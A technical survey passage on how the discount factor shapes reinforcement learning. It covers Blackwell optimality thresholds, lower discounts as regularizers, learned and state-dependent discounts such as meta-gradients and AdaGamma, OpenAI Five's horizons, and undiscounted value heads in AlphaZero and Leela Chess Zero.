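Defenders of discounting can reply that a high enough γ still leads to the right policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical result that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the discounts from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. A policy that stays optimal for all discounts close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, and it maximizes the average reward too. For the three paths in the first section, the optimal path changes at discounts of about 0.585 and 0.909, and the third path is Blackwell optimal.

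Each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the value curves of any two policies either coincide or cross finitely many times. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, there is a last crossing, and the ranking stays the same for every γ above it.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor, a level above which every policy optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. The classical definition guarantees only that a particular policy stays optimal, so another policy could tie with it at a given discount without being Blackwell optimal. Under the stronger definition, anyone who knows the level can find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem with a discount above it.

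The difficulty is knowing the level. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) analyses a task in which a small reward r_d distracts the agent from a larger one, R_max, that is D steps away. As with the crossing point of states X and Y, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the rewards and the delay:

γ* = (r_d/R_max)^(1/D)

An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 100 steps will prefer the larger reward only if its discount factor is above about 0.993. If the larger reward is only 1.01, the discount factor must be above about 0.9999. A learning agent doesn't know the rewards or the delay in advance.

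Given a complete description of the problem, mathematicians can at least calculate an upper bound on the threshold. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) derives the tightest bounds so far, for two-player games that include single-agent problems as a special case. It compares only policies that differ in one state, whereas earlier work compared every pair, and this leads to simpler polynomials. The bounds depend on the number of states, the largest reward, and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. They require whole-number rewards and rational probabilities, because without such restrictions the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1.

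The guarantees can be far too weak for practical use. Allamigeon and colleagues cite problems with n states in which the horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about a million for 60 states. Discounted problems take longer to solve as the horizon grows, and no one knows yet whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal policies in these games.

Choosing a very high γ brings back the slow, unstable learning described earlier. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that the approach works best when action gaps are large. Reward centering can help, but it can't identify the threshold.

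### Inferring the score from a critic's outputs

A single value estimate supports only weak conclusions about the score. If rewards are never negative, an accurate estimate is a lower bound on the expected total of the remaining rewards, because no discount weight is above 1. The bound can be very loose, as with the robot that had a starting value of 100 and a score of 1,000. If rewards can be negative, even an accurate estimate may exceed the expected total.

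The outputs from a whole episode are much more informative. On average, each reward equals V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1}), and adding this up over T steps gives

total = V(s₀) + (1−γ)[V(s₁) + … + V(s_{T−1})] − γV(s_T)

The last term is zero at a true ending. For the robot that stays upright, suppose the critic treats the 1,000-step limit as a cut-off rather than an ending and outputs 100 at every step. The formula gives 100 + 999 − 99 = 1,000, which is the correct score even though each output is only 100. The formula works only if the critic is accurate for the policy that produced the episode. If the log contains the rewards, adding them up is simpler.

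The critic's discount also isn't enough to determine which objective the policy is best for. With discounts above the Blackwell threshold, two agents can have the same optimal policy even though their critics' outputs differ tenfold. Below the threshold, an agent whose critic has a horizon of 100 steps may still act well at step 900, because the usual actor update gives late decisions full weight.

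## How a lower discount acts as a regularizer

When data are limited, training an agent with a lower discount than the one used for evaluation can produce a policy that performs better under the evaluation discount. The lower discount can act as a regularizer, which is a change that keeps a model from fitting noise in its data.

Predictions of distant rewards depend on many estimated transitions, and the errors build up. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it crashes, and its true chance of surviving each step is 99%. The agent estimates 98% from a small data set. Its estimated chance of surviving 10 steps is then fairly close, at 82% instead of 90%, but for 100 steps it is 13% instead of 37%. At γ = 0.99, the estimated value is 33.6 and the true value is 50.3, an error of 33%. At γ = 0.9, the two values are 8.5 and 9.2, an error of 8%.

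A shorter horizon therefore reduces variance but increases bias, as it did for noisy returns in the previous section. Here the noise comes from the small data set, so training for longer on the same data doesn't remove it.

### Tetris with a horizon of eight moves

Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found that lowering the discount had a large effect in Tetris, where the score is the undiscounted number of lines removed per game. Their program repeatedly applied the Bellman update and fitted the results with standard features of the board. With a discount of 1, it removed about 4,000 lines per game. With discounts between 0.84 and 0.88, which give horizons of six to eight moves, it removed slightly more than 20,000. The best earlier results with similar methods averaged about 6,000.

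The errors in this case come mainly from features that can't represent the true values, rather than from a lack of data. Petrik and Scherrer bound the total loss by the sum of a discount error and an approximation error. Writing γ for the training discount and γe for the evaluation discount, the bound is

loss ≤ (γe − γ)/((1 − γe)(1 − γ)) · Rmax + 2γ/(1 − γ)³ · εRmax

where ε is the error of each fit as a fraction of the largest possible value. Raising γ shrinks the first term and increases the second. In their example, with γe = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and rewards of up to 10, the bound is lowest at a γ of about 0.77, where it equals 69. At γ = 0.9 it is 180, although no policy can lose more than 100, the largest possible return.

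Petrik and Scherrer acknowledge that such bounds are too loose to explain the Tetris result. They suggest that sparse rewards are the real reason. A line has 10 squares and a piece has 4, so the program needs an average of 2.5 pieces to remove a line. The fit adds error at every move, so a lower discount removes more error than reward. This explanation is also incomplete. If the true discount is 0.99, their refined bound predicts a benefit only when ε is at least 0.4, and a critic that gives every state the same value can already achieve an ε of 0.5.

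### Why longer horizons need more data

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied errors caused by limited data. Their agent estimates transition probabilities from samples, treats the estimates as exact, and computes the best policy for a chosen training discount. The more policies the agent has to choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only by chance.

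The discount affects how many policies could be optimal. Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count every policy that would be optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, there is only one such policy if there are no ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward in each state. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, unless the best available reward is the same in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

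The proof that raising γ removes no policy from the set of those that can be optimal uses a slower version of the environment. Suppose a policy is optimal in the original environment at γ = 0.9. In the slower version, the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 on each step and otherwise moves as before, collecting the usual reward either way. At γ = 0.99, every policy in the slower version has exactly ten times the value it had in the original at γ = 0.9, so the ranking is the same and the policy is still optimal.

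Jiang and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γe − γ)/((1 − γe)(1 − γ)) · Rmax + 2Rmax/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of samples for each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the discount error from the Tetris analysis. The second term grows with γ because both 1/(1−γ)² and |Π| increase, and it shrinks as the agent collects more data.

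If we hold |Π| at its maximum, the horizon that minimizes the bound is proportional to √n, so doubling the horizon takes four times as much data. But the horizons calculated this way are far too short for the amount of data. With 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, the best horizon reaches 10 steps only with about 11,000 samples of each state-action pair.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems of this size with γe = 0.99. Each data set contained 5 to 50 runs of 10 random steps. As the training discount increased, the loss fell and then rose. The best training discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and was higher for larger data sets. A search program with an accurate simulator showed a similar pattern: its best search depth increased with the number of simulated runs.

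The best γ therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the task. Jiang and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, computing a policy from part of the data and evaluating it on a model estimated from the rest. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed discount at every data size. They warn that a small held-out set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

### The penalty inside a lower discount

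Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly what a lower discount does in TD learning. They analyse TD(0), the one-step update from the first section. For a critic with weights θ, it is

θ ← θ + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]∇V(s)

where ∇V(s) is the direction in which changing the weights raises V(s) fastest. Training at the higher discount γe produces the same update if the engineer makes three changes:

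- multiply every reward by γe/γ
- replace the learning rate α with α′ = αγ/γe
- add a penalty λV(s)² to the loss, with λ = (γe − γ)/(2γ)

The modified update is

θ ← θ + α′[(γe/γ)r + γeV(s′) − V(s)]∇V(s) − α′∇(λV(s)²)

To prove that the two updates are equal, start from the original and take out a factor of γ/γe:

α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] = α′[(γe/γ)r + γeV(s′) − (γe/γ)V(s)]

The last term, (γe/γ)V(s), equals V(s) + 2λV(s). The V(s) part belongs to the ordinary TD error at γe. Multiplying the other part by ∇V(s) gives 2λV(s)∇V(s), the gradient of λV(s)². The two critics' updates are therefore identical, so if they start with the same weights and see the same samples, they stay identical throughout training.

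With γe = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.09/1.8 = 0.05, the rewards are multiplied by 1.1, and the learning rate is multiplied by 0.909. In the first section's example, V(s) was 5, V(s′) was 6, the reward was 1 and α was 0.1, and the update at γ = 0.9 raised V(s) to 5.14. In the modified version, the target is 1.1 + 0.99 × 6 = 7.04, so the TD error is 2.04. The penalty subtracts 2 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.5, which leaves 1.54. Multiplying by the new learning rate of 0.0909 gives 0.14, so V(s) again becomes 5.14.

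The right penalty coefficient depends on how the code defines the loss. The value λ = 0.05 is for a loss that uses half the squared TD error. If the code uses the full squared error, the equivalent coefficient is 0.1.

Amit and colleagues prove similar results for SARSA, which learns Q values, and for targets that contain several rewards before bootstrapping. The penalty grows with the length of the target. For five-step targets and the same two discounts, λ is about 0.31.

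### What the penalty does to a critic's outputs

The penalty pulls every value towards zero, including negative ones. Even a λ of 0.05 can change values a lot, because bootstrapping carries its effect from state to state. If the reward is 1 on every step forever, the scaled rewards alone would give a value of 110 at γe = 0.99. With the penalty, training settles at 10, the ordinary value at γ = 0.9.

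The average penalty is λ times the mean of V(s)² over the data, so it comes mostly from states the agent visits often, and unvisited states add nothing. In a network that shares weights between states, the frequently visited states therefore influence those weights most. Amit and colleagues expected this to make a lower discount less useful when visits are very uneven.

A standard L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights to the loss. If the critic has a separate table entry for each state and the targets are fixed, this penalty shrinks a state's estimate by a larger fraction when the state has less data. With a coefficient of 0.01, it reduces the estimate by 4% for a state that supplies half the data and by 67% for a state that supplies 1%. The penalty from the lower discount, with λ = 0.05, instead reduces every visited state's estimate by 9%, because a state with more data also has a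 proportionally larger penalty. In a table, the two methods are equivalent only if the data cover all states equally, and even then the rewards and learning rate need the adjustments above.

### When the penalty helps

Amit and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random 4×4 grids with γe = 0.99. One goal state had an average reward of 1, and the others averaged between −0.5 and 0.5. The critic estimated the values of a random policy from runs of 50 steps. With few runs, a training discount below 0.99 gave estimates that were significantly closer to the true values at 0.99 and ranked the states more accurately.

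The improvement in the raw estimates probably depends on the rewards being small. They averaged only about 0.06 across the states, so shrinking the estimates towards zero did little harm. If every reward were close to 1, the true values would be near 100, but a critic trained at γ = 0.9 would output about 10 regardless of how much data it had.

In tests with 400 samples, a lower discount helped more when the samples covered the states evenly, as Amit and colleagues had expected. It also helped more when the mixing time was long, meaning that the agent's starting state affects where it is for many steps. A short run then covers only part of the environment, so the estimates vary more between data sets.

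An L2 penalty at the full discount of 0.99 worked about as well as a lower discount on the grids, and the benefit of each shrank when the data were uneven. Combining them could work considerably better than using either alone.

For continuous control, Amit and colleagues trained TD3 on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and measured the undiscounted total reward. Discounts around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and the best discount was generally lower with less experience. An L2 penalty on the critic's weights, with γ fixed at 0.999, helped less than a lower discount on some robots and more on others, especially when experience was scarce. The results varied so much between robots that Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best discount in each environment.

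The robot results are weaker evidence for the regularization account than the grid results. The agents collected their own data, so changing γ also changed that data. A lower discount could also have helped because useful features for long horizons are difficult to learn, as described in the previous section.

### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns entirely from stored data and can't try actions to check its estimates. Actions that are rare in the data can therefore keep values that are far too high. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) identifies two ways a lower discount helps.

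One effect of a lower γ is to trade more bias for less variance. The paper's bound for a common type of offline algorithm contains the same discount error as before, plus a term that grows with 1/(1−γ)² and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. This second term is larger when the data poorly covers the actions that the best policy would take, so the best γ is lower.

The other is pessimism. Hu and colleagues prove that planning at a discount of (1−ε)γe is equivalent to planning at γe for the worst case in a set of environments. In these environments, the agent moves as usual with probability 1−ε and otherwise lands in a state drawn from an arbitrary distribution. In the worst case, that state is always the one with the lowest value. This outcome is equally bad whatever the agent does, so it shifts all values by the same constant and affects decisions only by reducing the weight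 of the normal future. With γe = 0.99 and a planning discount of 0.95, the agent plans as if it had a 4% chance on every step of landing in the worst state.

Hu and colleagues trained three offline algorithms on small data sets from simulated robots, each with 50 runs from a moderately good policy and up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. In the table, a score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

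| Robot and algorithm | Random fragments | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at lower γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, TD3+BC (lower γ = 0.95) | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper, BCQ (lower γ = 0.9) | 0 | 52.8 | 40.3 |
| | 100 | 1.0 | 41.6 |
| Half-cheetah, COMBO (lower γ = 0.95) | 0 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| | 100 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

On the walker and hopper, TD3+BC and BCQ lost almost all their performance at γ = 0.99 when the data contained many random fragments. A lower discount prevented this, but when the data were clean, it lowered scores by about 10 points for the walker and 12 for the hopper. On the half-cheetah, the discount made little difference for any of the algorithms. The best discount was higher when there was more data or when another part of the algorithm already regularized it strongly.

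A lower discount also helped SAC with 50 critics, which had no other protection designed for offline data. When controlling a robotic hand that twirls a pen, it scored 3.6 at γ = 0.99 and 97.1 at γ = 0.95. On a task that involved moving a ball, it scored below 1 at either discount. Hu and colleagues found that this approach was still worse than the best offline algorithms, and they attribute the gap to using the same discount for every state and action. More targeted methods can be pessimistic only where the data are thin.

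Unlike Petrik and Scherrer, Hu and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards raise the best discount by shrinking the error term. Even so, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98 increased the success rate from 37.8% to 45.7% in a large maze with a reward only at the goal. In the smallest maze, the success rate was about 87% at both discounts.

### When the agent can't see the full state

A shorter horizon may also reduce performance less when the agent has incomplete information. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) measures this loss relative to the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising the discount factor no longer changes the best policy.

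*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies the loss from planning with a short horizon when the model is accurate. The loss depends on how much the best policy's value differs between states and on how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. If actions have no influence on the next state, the agent loses nothing by planning with γ = 0.

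Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinguishable observations. With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower, and a short horizon reduced performance less. With a single observation, planning with γ = 0 was enough, because the agent couldn't tell where its action would take it. The calculations used exact probabilities, so the lower discount was not correcting for noisy estimates. The agents also had no memory. In practice, memory could restore some of the missing information and make planning ahead more useful.

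Lefebvre and Durand also trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart, with random noise added to the sensor readings. They tested discounts of 0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98. Without noise, 0.98 worked best. With moderate noise, some lower discounts did better, and with strong noise the agent failed at every discount. They tested nothing between 0.73 (a horizon of about four steps) and 0.98 (50 steps), so the best discount under moderate noise could still be fairly high.

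### Where a lower discount does worse

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, argue that a lower discount regularizes in the wrong places. They consider an agent that plans with estimated transition probabilities, and prove that lowering its discount leads to the same policy as adding imaginary transitions to the data while keeping the discount at γe. The imaginary transitions lead to the same distribution of next states whatever the state and action. For each action in each state, the number of imaginary transitions is

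(γe − γ)/γ × the number of real transitions

At γe = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.1, which is also the value of 2λ in the TD penalty. An action with 10 real samples gets 1 imaginary one, and an action with 1,000 real samples gets 100. More data therefore never reduces the relative weight of the imaginary transitions, even for actions whose effects the agent knows well. If the number of imaginary transitions were fixed, their influence would fade as real data accumulated.

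Rathnam and colleagues compared lowering the discount with adding a fixed number of imaginary transitions in several environments. Adding transitions led to better policies in random 10-state problems and in River Swim, where the agent can drift left to a small reward or swim right against a current to a larger one. The two approaches performed similarly on 4×4 grids and in a simulator of cancer treatment. When every action had the same amount of data, they produced identical policies, as the proof implies.

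They also derived a formula that sets the strength of regularization separately for each state and action. Without tuning, it performed close to or better than the best single setting. A version for model-free Q critics did worse than the model-based methods.

*AdaGamma* (2026) cites the research on regularization partly to motivate letting the discount vary with the state. A state-dependent discount would not reproduce the method of Rathnam and colleagues, because their proof requires the imaginary transitions to add the same constant to the value of every action. If the regularization strength varies between actions, the added amounts differ and can change the policy.

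The equivalence applies to policies but not to values. An agent with a lower discount factor and an agent with imaginary transitions can choose the same actions while their critics output very different value estimates, because only the first critic has the shorter horizon.

A lower discount can also do worse because the task requires a long horizon, as Nguyen and colleagues found with the plain reward in their genetic-algorithm experiment. Uneven action gaps can make low discounts fail too, even if every estimate is fairly accurate.

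Researchers have no reliable formula for the best discount, so they still search for it by trial and error, and the results can be hard to interpret. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three discounts on maze tasks. In one large maze, the success rate was 65.9% at γ = 0.98, 87.0% at 0.99 and 50.8% at 0.995. But the method also uses γ to set how many steps it groups together during training. At 0.995 the average group was 200 steps long, as long as a whole episode in some of the data, so part of the drop may come from the grouping rather than from discounting.

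## Discounts that change during training or from state to state

Engineers can raise the discount factor γ while the agent learns, let an algorithm adjust it, or give each state its own discount. The meaning of a critic's output then depends on when in training it was produced or on which states lie ahead, so a single γ from a configuration file isn't enough to interpret it.

### Raising γ on a schedule

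A low discount early in training limits the damage from bad value estimates, because each target contains less of the next estimate. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with DQN on five Atari games. After every 250,000 steps they applied

γ_new = 1 − 0.98(1 − γ)

which lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. The discount reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, so it must have started near 0.95, and the horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100.

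At that point, the schedule had a higher average score than a constant discount of 0.99 in four of the five games. In Q\*bert, the schedule averaged 13,031 and the constant discount averaged 7,960. In Seaquest, the averages were 6,095 and 4,072, but the whole gain came from two of the schedule's five runs, which scored above 11,000. The other three scored near 2,600, below every run with the constant discount. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a low discount reduces exploration and can leave the agent stuck in a local optimum.

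By 50 million steps, the lead had shrunk to 8% in Q\*bert and disappeared in Seaquest, so faster learning accounted for much of the benefit. When γ kept rising past 0.99, the critic severely overestimated values, and scores fell.

The robotics paper *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) uses a steeper schedule. The discount starts at γ = 0, which keeps a new network's random estimates out of the targets, and reaches its final value after 10,000 iterations.

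A critic's value estimates can also lag behind changes in the discount. If an agent earns 1 on every step and γ jumps from 0.99 to 0.999, each round of exact Bellman updates removes only 0.1% of the remaining gap to the new value, so closing half the gap takes 693 rounds. During those rounds, the estimates are wrong for both the old discount and the new one.

### OpenAI Five's horizon in game time

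OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each agent makes a decision every 0.133 seconds. In a June post, OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it said increased the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. These figures match the half-life formula, ln 0.5/ln γ, which gives 346 and 2,310 decisions, or 46 and 308 seconds.

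However, the post describes an earlier version of the system. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports a wider range for the agent that beat the champions. It gives the horizon in seconds, as the time per decision divided by 1−γ. The table converts between the two descriptions and adds Rerun, a second agent that the team trained from scratch with the final code.

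| Training run | γ | Horizon | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 version | 0.998 to 0.9997 | 67 s to 7.4 min | 46 s to 5.1 min |
| Final OpenAI Five | 0.99778 to 0.99984 | 60 s to 14 min | 42 s to 9.7 min |
| Rerun | 0.99926 to 0.99963 | 3 min to 6 min | 2.1 min to 4.2 min |

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives only the final discount, 1 − 1/6300, which matches the 14-minute horizon. At that discount, a reward 45 minutes away has a weight of 4%. The weight would be 0.2% at a discount of 0.9997 and practically zero at 0.998.

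Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with longer ones. Its win rate against the starting agent rose with the horizon, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). But Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five with a horizon that never exceeded six minutes, so a longer one wasn't necessary for that level of play.

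OpenAI Five's network also has outputs with other discounts. One predicts whether a hero will soon help destroy a particular building, with a horizon of two minutes. If the hero were certain to do this in exactly two minutes, the correct output would be 37%. Berner and colleagues warn against reading these outputs as calibrated probabilities. Another output estimates the chance of winning, without a discount.

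### Learning γ by gradient descent

A schedule requires someone to choose its shape in advance. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm adjust γ from experience. An inner update trains the agent on one sample of experience with the current γ. An outer step then evaluates the updated agent on a second sample with a fixed discount γ′, and calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed the result. If θ′ stands for the weights after the inner update and J′ for the outer loss, the chain rule gives

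dJ′/dγ = (dJ′/dθ′) · (dθ′/dγ)

The algorithm moves γ a small step in the direction that lowers J′. θ′ also depends on γ through every earlier update, but in the Atari experiments the calculation included only the latest one.

The first section's TD update can serve as an example, with V(s) = 5, V(s′) = 6, a reward of 1 and α = 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the inner update raises V(s) to 5.14, and every extra 0.01 of γ adds 0.006. If the second sample gives a return of 7 from s, calculated with γ′, the estimate is too low, so the outer step raises γ. For an agent that chooses actions, the outer loss instead favours policies that are more likely to take actions with high returns under γ′.

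When γ changes during training, the critic's weights still fit returns at earlier discounts. Xu and colleagues therefore give the current γ to both the critic and the policy as an extra input, so that both can learn what to output at each discount. On 57 Atari games with γ′ = 0.995, this agent's median score was 268% of the human level. Without the extra input, the median was 183%, below the 212% of an agent with a constant discount of 0.995. Interpreting such a critic's value estimates requires knowing which γ it received along with the state.

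The method still requires someone to choose a discount, γ′. With γ′ = 0.99, learning γ raised the median from 144% to 233%, but changing the constant discount from 0.99 to 0.995 achieved about three-quarters of that gain. Agent57 instead chooses among several preset discounts. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) learns the whole update target with a neural network, so the target doesn't need a separate γ.

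Xu and colleagues also let γ differ between states. In a small chain that alternated between steady rewards of 0.1 and pure noise, the algorithm learned a low γ for the noisy states and a high γ for the others. In early Atari tests, however, state-dependent settings did not help significantly.

### Discounts attached to transitions

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) makes the discount a function γ(s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the next state. The weight on a reward is the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. If the discount is constant, this product is γ^k, where k is the number of those transitions. A discount of 0 ends an episode by removing all later rewards from the return, even if the agent continues from a new starting position.

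White demonstrates the idea with a taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Each move costs 1, turns cost a little extra, and turns with a passenger aboard cost double. The discount is 0.99 everywhere except at the pickup:

- With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup, the taxi arrives facing a useful direction for the rest of the trip, and the total reward is −7.7.
- With a discount of 0, the costs after the pickup don't count. The taxi takes the easiest route to the passenger, has to turn more afterwards, and gets −8.
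- With a discount of 0 on the *state* of being at the pickup point with a passenger, the taxi never completes the trip. It keeps leaving and re-entering that state, because each return cuts off all later costs.

The last agent's critic values the detour at −2.6, higher than delivering the passenger. When future rewards are negative, a low discount factor in later states makes the current state look better than it is.

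White keeps every discount between 0 and 1, but Pitis argues from decision theory that a discount that depends on the state and action may exceed 1. A single step could then magnify differences between value estimates instead of shrinking them, so the usual convergence proof doesn't apply directly. Pitis leaves a convergence proof for this more general setting and practical tests to future work.

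Transition-dependent discounts are also useful when some of an agent's steps take no time in the environment. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in K denoising steps. Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv, in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a separate decision. They set the discount to 1 on these steps and use the ordinary γ only when the environment advances. If they applied a discount of 0.99 at every denoising step, with K = 10, each environment step would have a discount of 0.99^10, about 0.904. The horizon would be about 10 environment steps instead of 100, and adding more denoising steps would shorten it further.

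### A learned discount for every state

*AdaGamma* trains a small separate network to output a discount γ(s) for each state. A sigmoid function keeps the output between 0.9 and 0.999, which corresponds to horizons of 10 to 1,000 steps. The critic's target becomes r + γ(s)V(s′).

Training this network to minimize the squared TD error lets it reduce the error by lowering γ(s), because γ(s) is part of the target. A lower γ(s) makes the target depend less on the uncertain estimate V(s′). In a test on a robot navigation task, the discounts collapsed to almost the same value in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014 between states. Measuring the error on held-out data didn't help, and the discounts settled at the minimum of 0.9 on all three main tasks.

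AdaGamma instead compares r + γ(s)V(s′) with a return G that contains several actual rewards (five in most of the experiments) before bootstrapping. A separate reference discount γ̄ determines G, and the training step for γ(s) treats G as a constant. For a single transition, the best fit is

γ(s) = (G − r)/V(s′)

If r = 1, V(s′) = 50 and G = 49.5, the best discount is 0.97, and a lower one makes the fit worse. In the navigation test, this objective kept the standard deviation between states at about 0.022, even without AdaGamma's three extra penalties on the discounts, so the change of target is what prevents the collapse.

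The learned differences between states are harder to interpret. If the critic were exact for a constant discount γ̄ and the data came from the current policy, γ̄ would fit every state (ignoring the bonus for randomness that SAC adds to its values). The variation must therefore come partly from errors in the critic, outdated data or the bonus. A low γ(s) may indicate an unreliable estimate rather than a state where the future matters less.

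The table shows the average scores of SAC on two simulated robots, over five runs.

| Robot | Constant 0.99 | Best constant tested | AdaGamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,346 (γ = 0.98) | 6,908 |
| Ant | 3,101 | 3,779 (γ = 0.975) | 4,130 |

On both robots, a better constant discount would have achieved about two-thirds of AdaGamma's improvement over 0.99. The remaining difference on the ant is small compared with the standard deviation of 1,155 across AdaGamma's runs. Constants equal to AdaGamma's average learned discounts scored 5,830 and 3,462, worse than the best constants.

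On the navigation task, AdaGamma reduced SAC's average safety cost from 52.5 to 29.4, still above the limit of 25. Its average discount was 0.9989, so the discount in most states must have been very close to the maximum of 0.999. The safety cost may have fallen more because the discount rose from its starting value of 0.98 than because it varied between states.

JD Logistics also tested AdaGamma for four weeks on about a million users of a coupon recommendation system. The recommendations led to more orders in the AdaGamma group than in a group with standard SAC, while spending on coupons was nearly equal. The test had no group with a retuned constant discount, so it can't show how much of the gain required a separate discount for each state.

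### A low value without a low reward

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂ without reward, then receives one reward in s₃, where the episode ends. The table compares three such routes.

| Route | Discounts in s₀, s₁, s₂ | Weight on the reward | Reward | V(s₀) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.970 | 10 | 9.70 |
| B | 0.99, 0.5, 0.99 | 0.490 | 10 | 4.90 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.970 | 5 | 4.85 |

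Routes B and C have almost the same value at the start, but B leads to twice the reward. AdaGamma can't set a discount as low as 0.5, but ten states in a row with a discount of 0.9 would reduce the weight on a later reward to 0.35, compared with 0.99 if the discount were 0.999.

On route B, the critic's output goes from 4.90 to 4.95, then to 9.90 and 10. The jump after s₁ looks as if the agent's prospects have improved, but the agent has received no reward and everything has gone as expected. An analyst who assumed a constant discount of 0.99 would calculate the reward in s₁ as 4.95 − 0.99 × 9.90, or about −4.85, a penalty that never occurred. With the correct discount of 0.5, the result is 0. A log of such a critic's outputs therefore needs to include the discount at every step.

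## Why game engines' win estimates ignore how quickly the win comes

Programs that learn chess and Go by playing against themselves usually don't discount future rewards. This makes their critics' outputs easy to interpret, because 0.6 means the same thing with 10 moves left as with 100. But without a discount, the program also has no incentive to win sooner.

### One label for every position in a game

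AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it trains its value head, the output layer that serves as its critic. When a game ends, the program records the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Every position from the game gets this result as its label, seen from the side of the player to move. Training then minimizes (z − v)², where v is the head's output. A squared error is smallest at the average, so the head learns

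v ≈ E[z | s]

which is the expected result from position s. In terms of the return, every reward is zero except the one at the end, and γ is 1. If White wins, a position with White to move gets the label 1 whether it arose on move 5 or on move 70.

The same expected result can describe different prospects. An output of 0.6 could mean 60% wins and 40% draws, or 80% wins and 20% losses. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero for chess that volunteers train, removes this ambiguity by predicting the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Its value head has done this since February 2019, according to *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023). *Neural network topology* (Leela Chess Zero) describes the head as three outputs with a softmax, a function that makes them positive and add up to 1. The search still needs one number, so the program combines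 the three with a formula. The simplest is Q = W − L, the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss.

The three outputs distinguish a drawish position from a risky one, but none of them measures how soon the game will end. A certain win is W = 1, D = 0, L = 0 no matter how many moves it takes.

### Why certain wins tie

Suppose one move wins by force in 5 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and another in 75. With a discount factor γ, their values would be γ^5 and γ^75, which both equal 1 when γ = 1.

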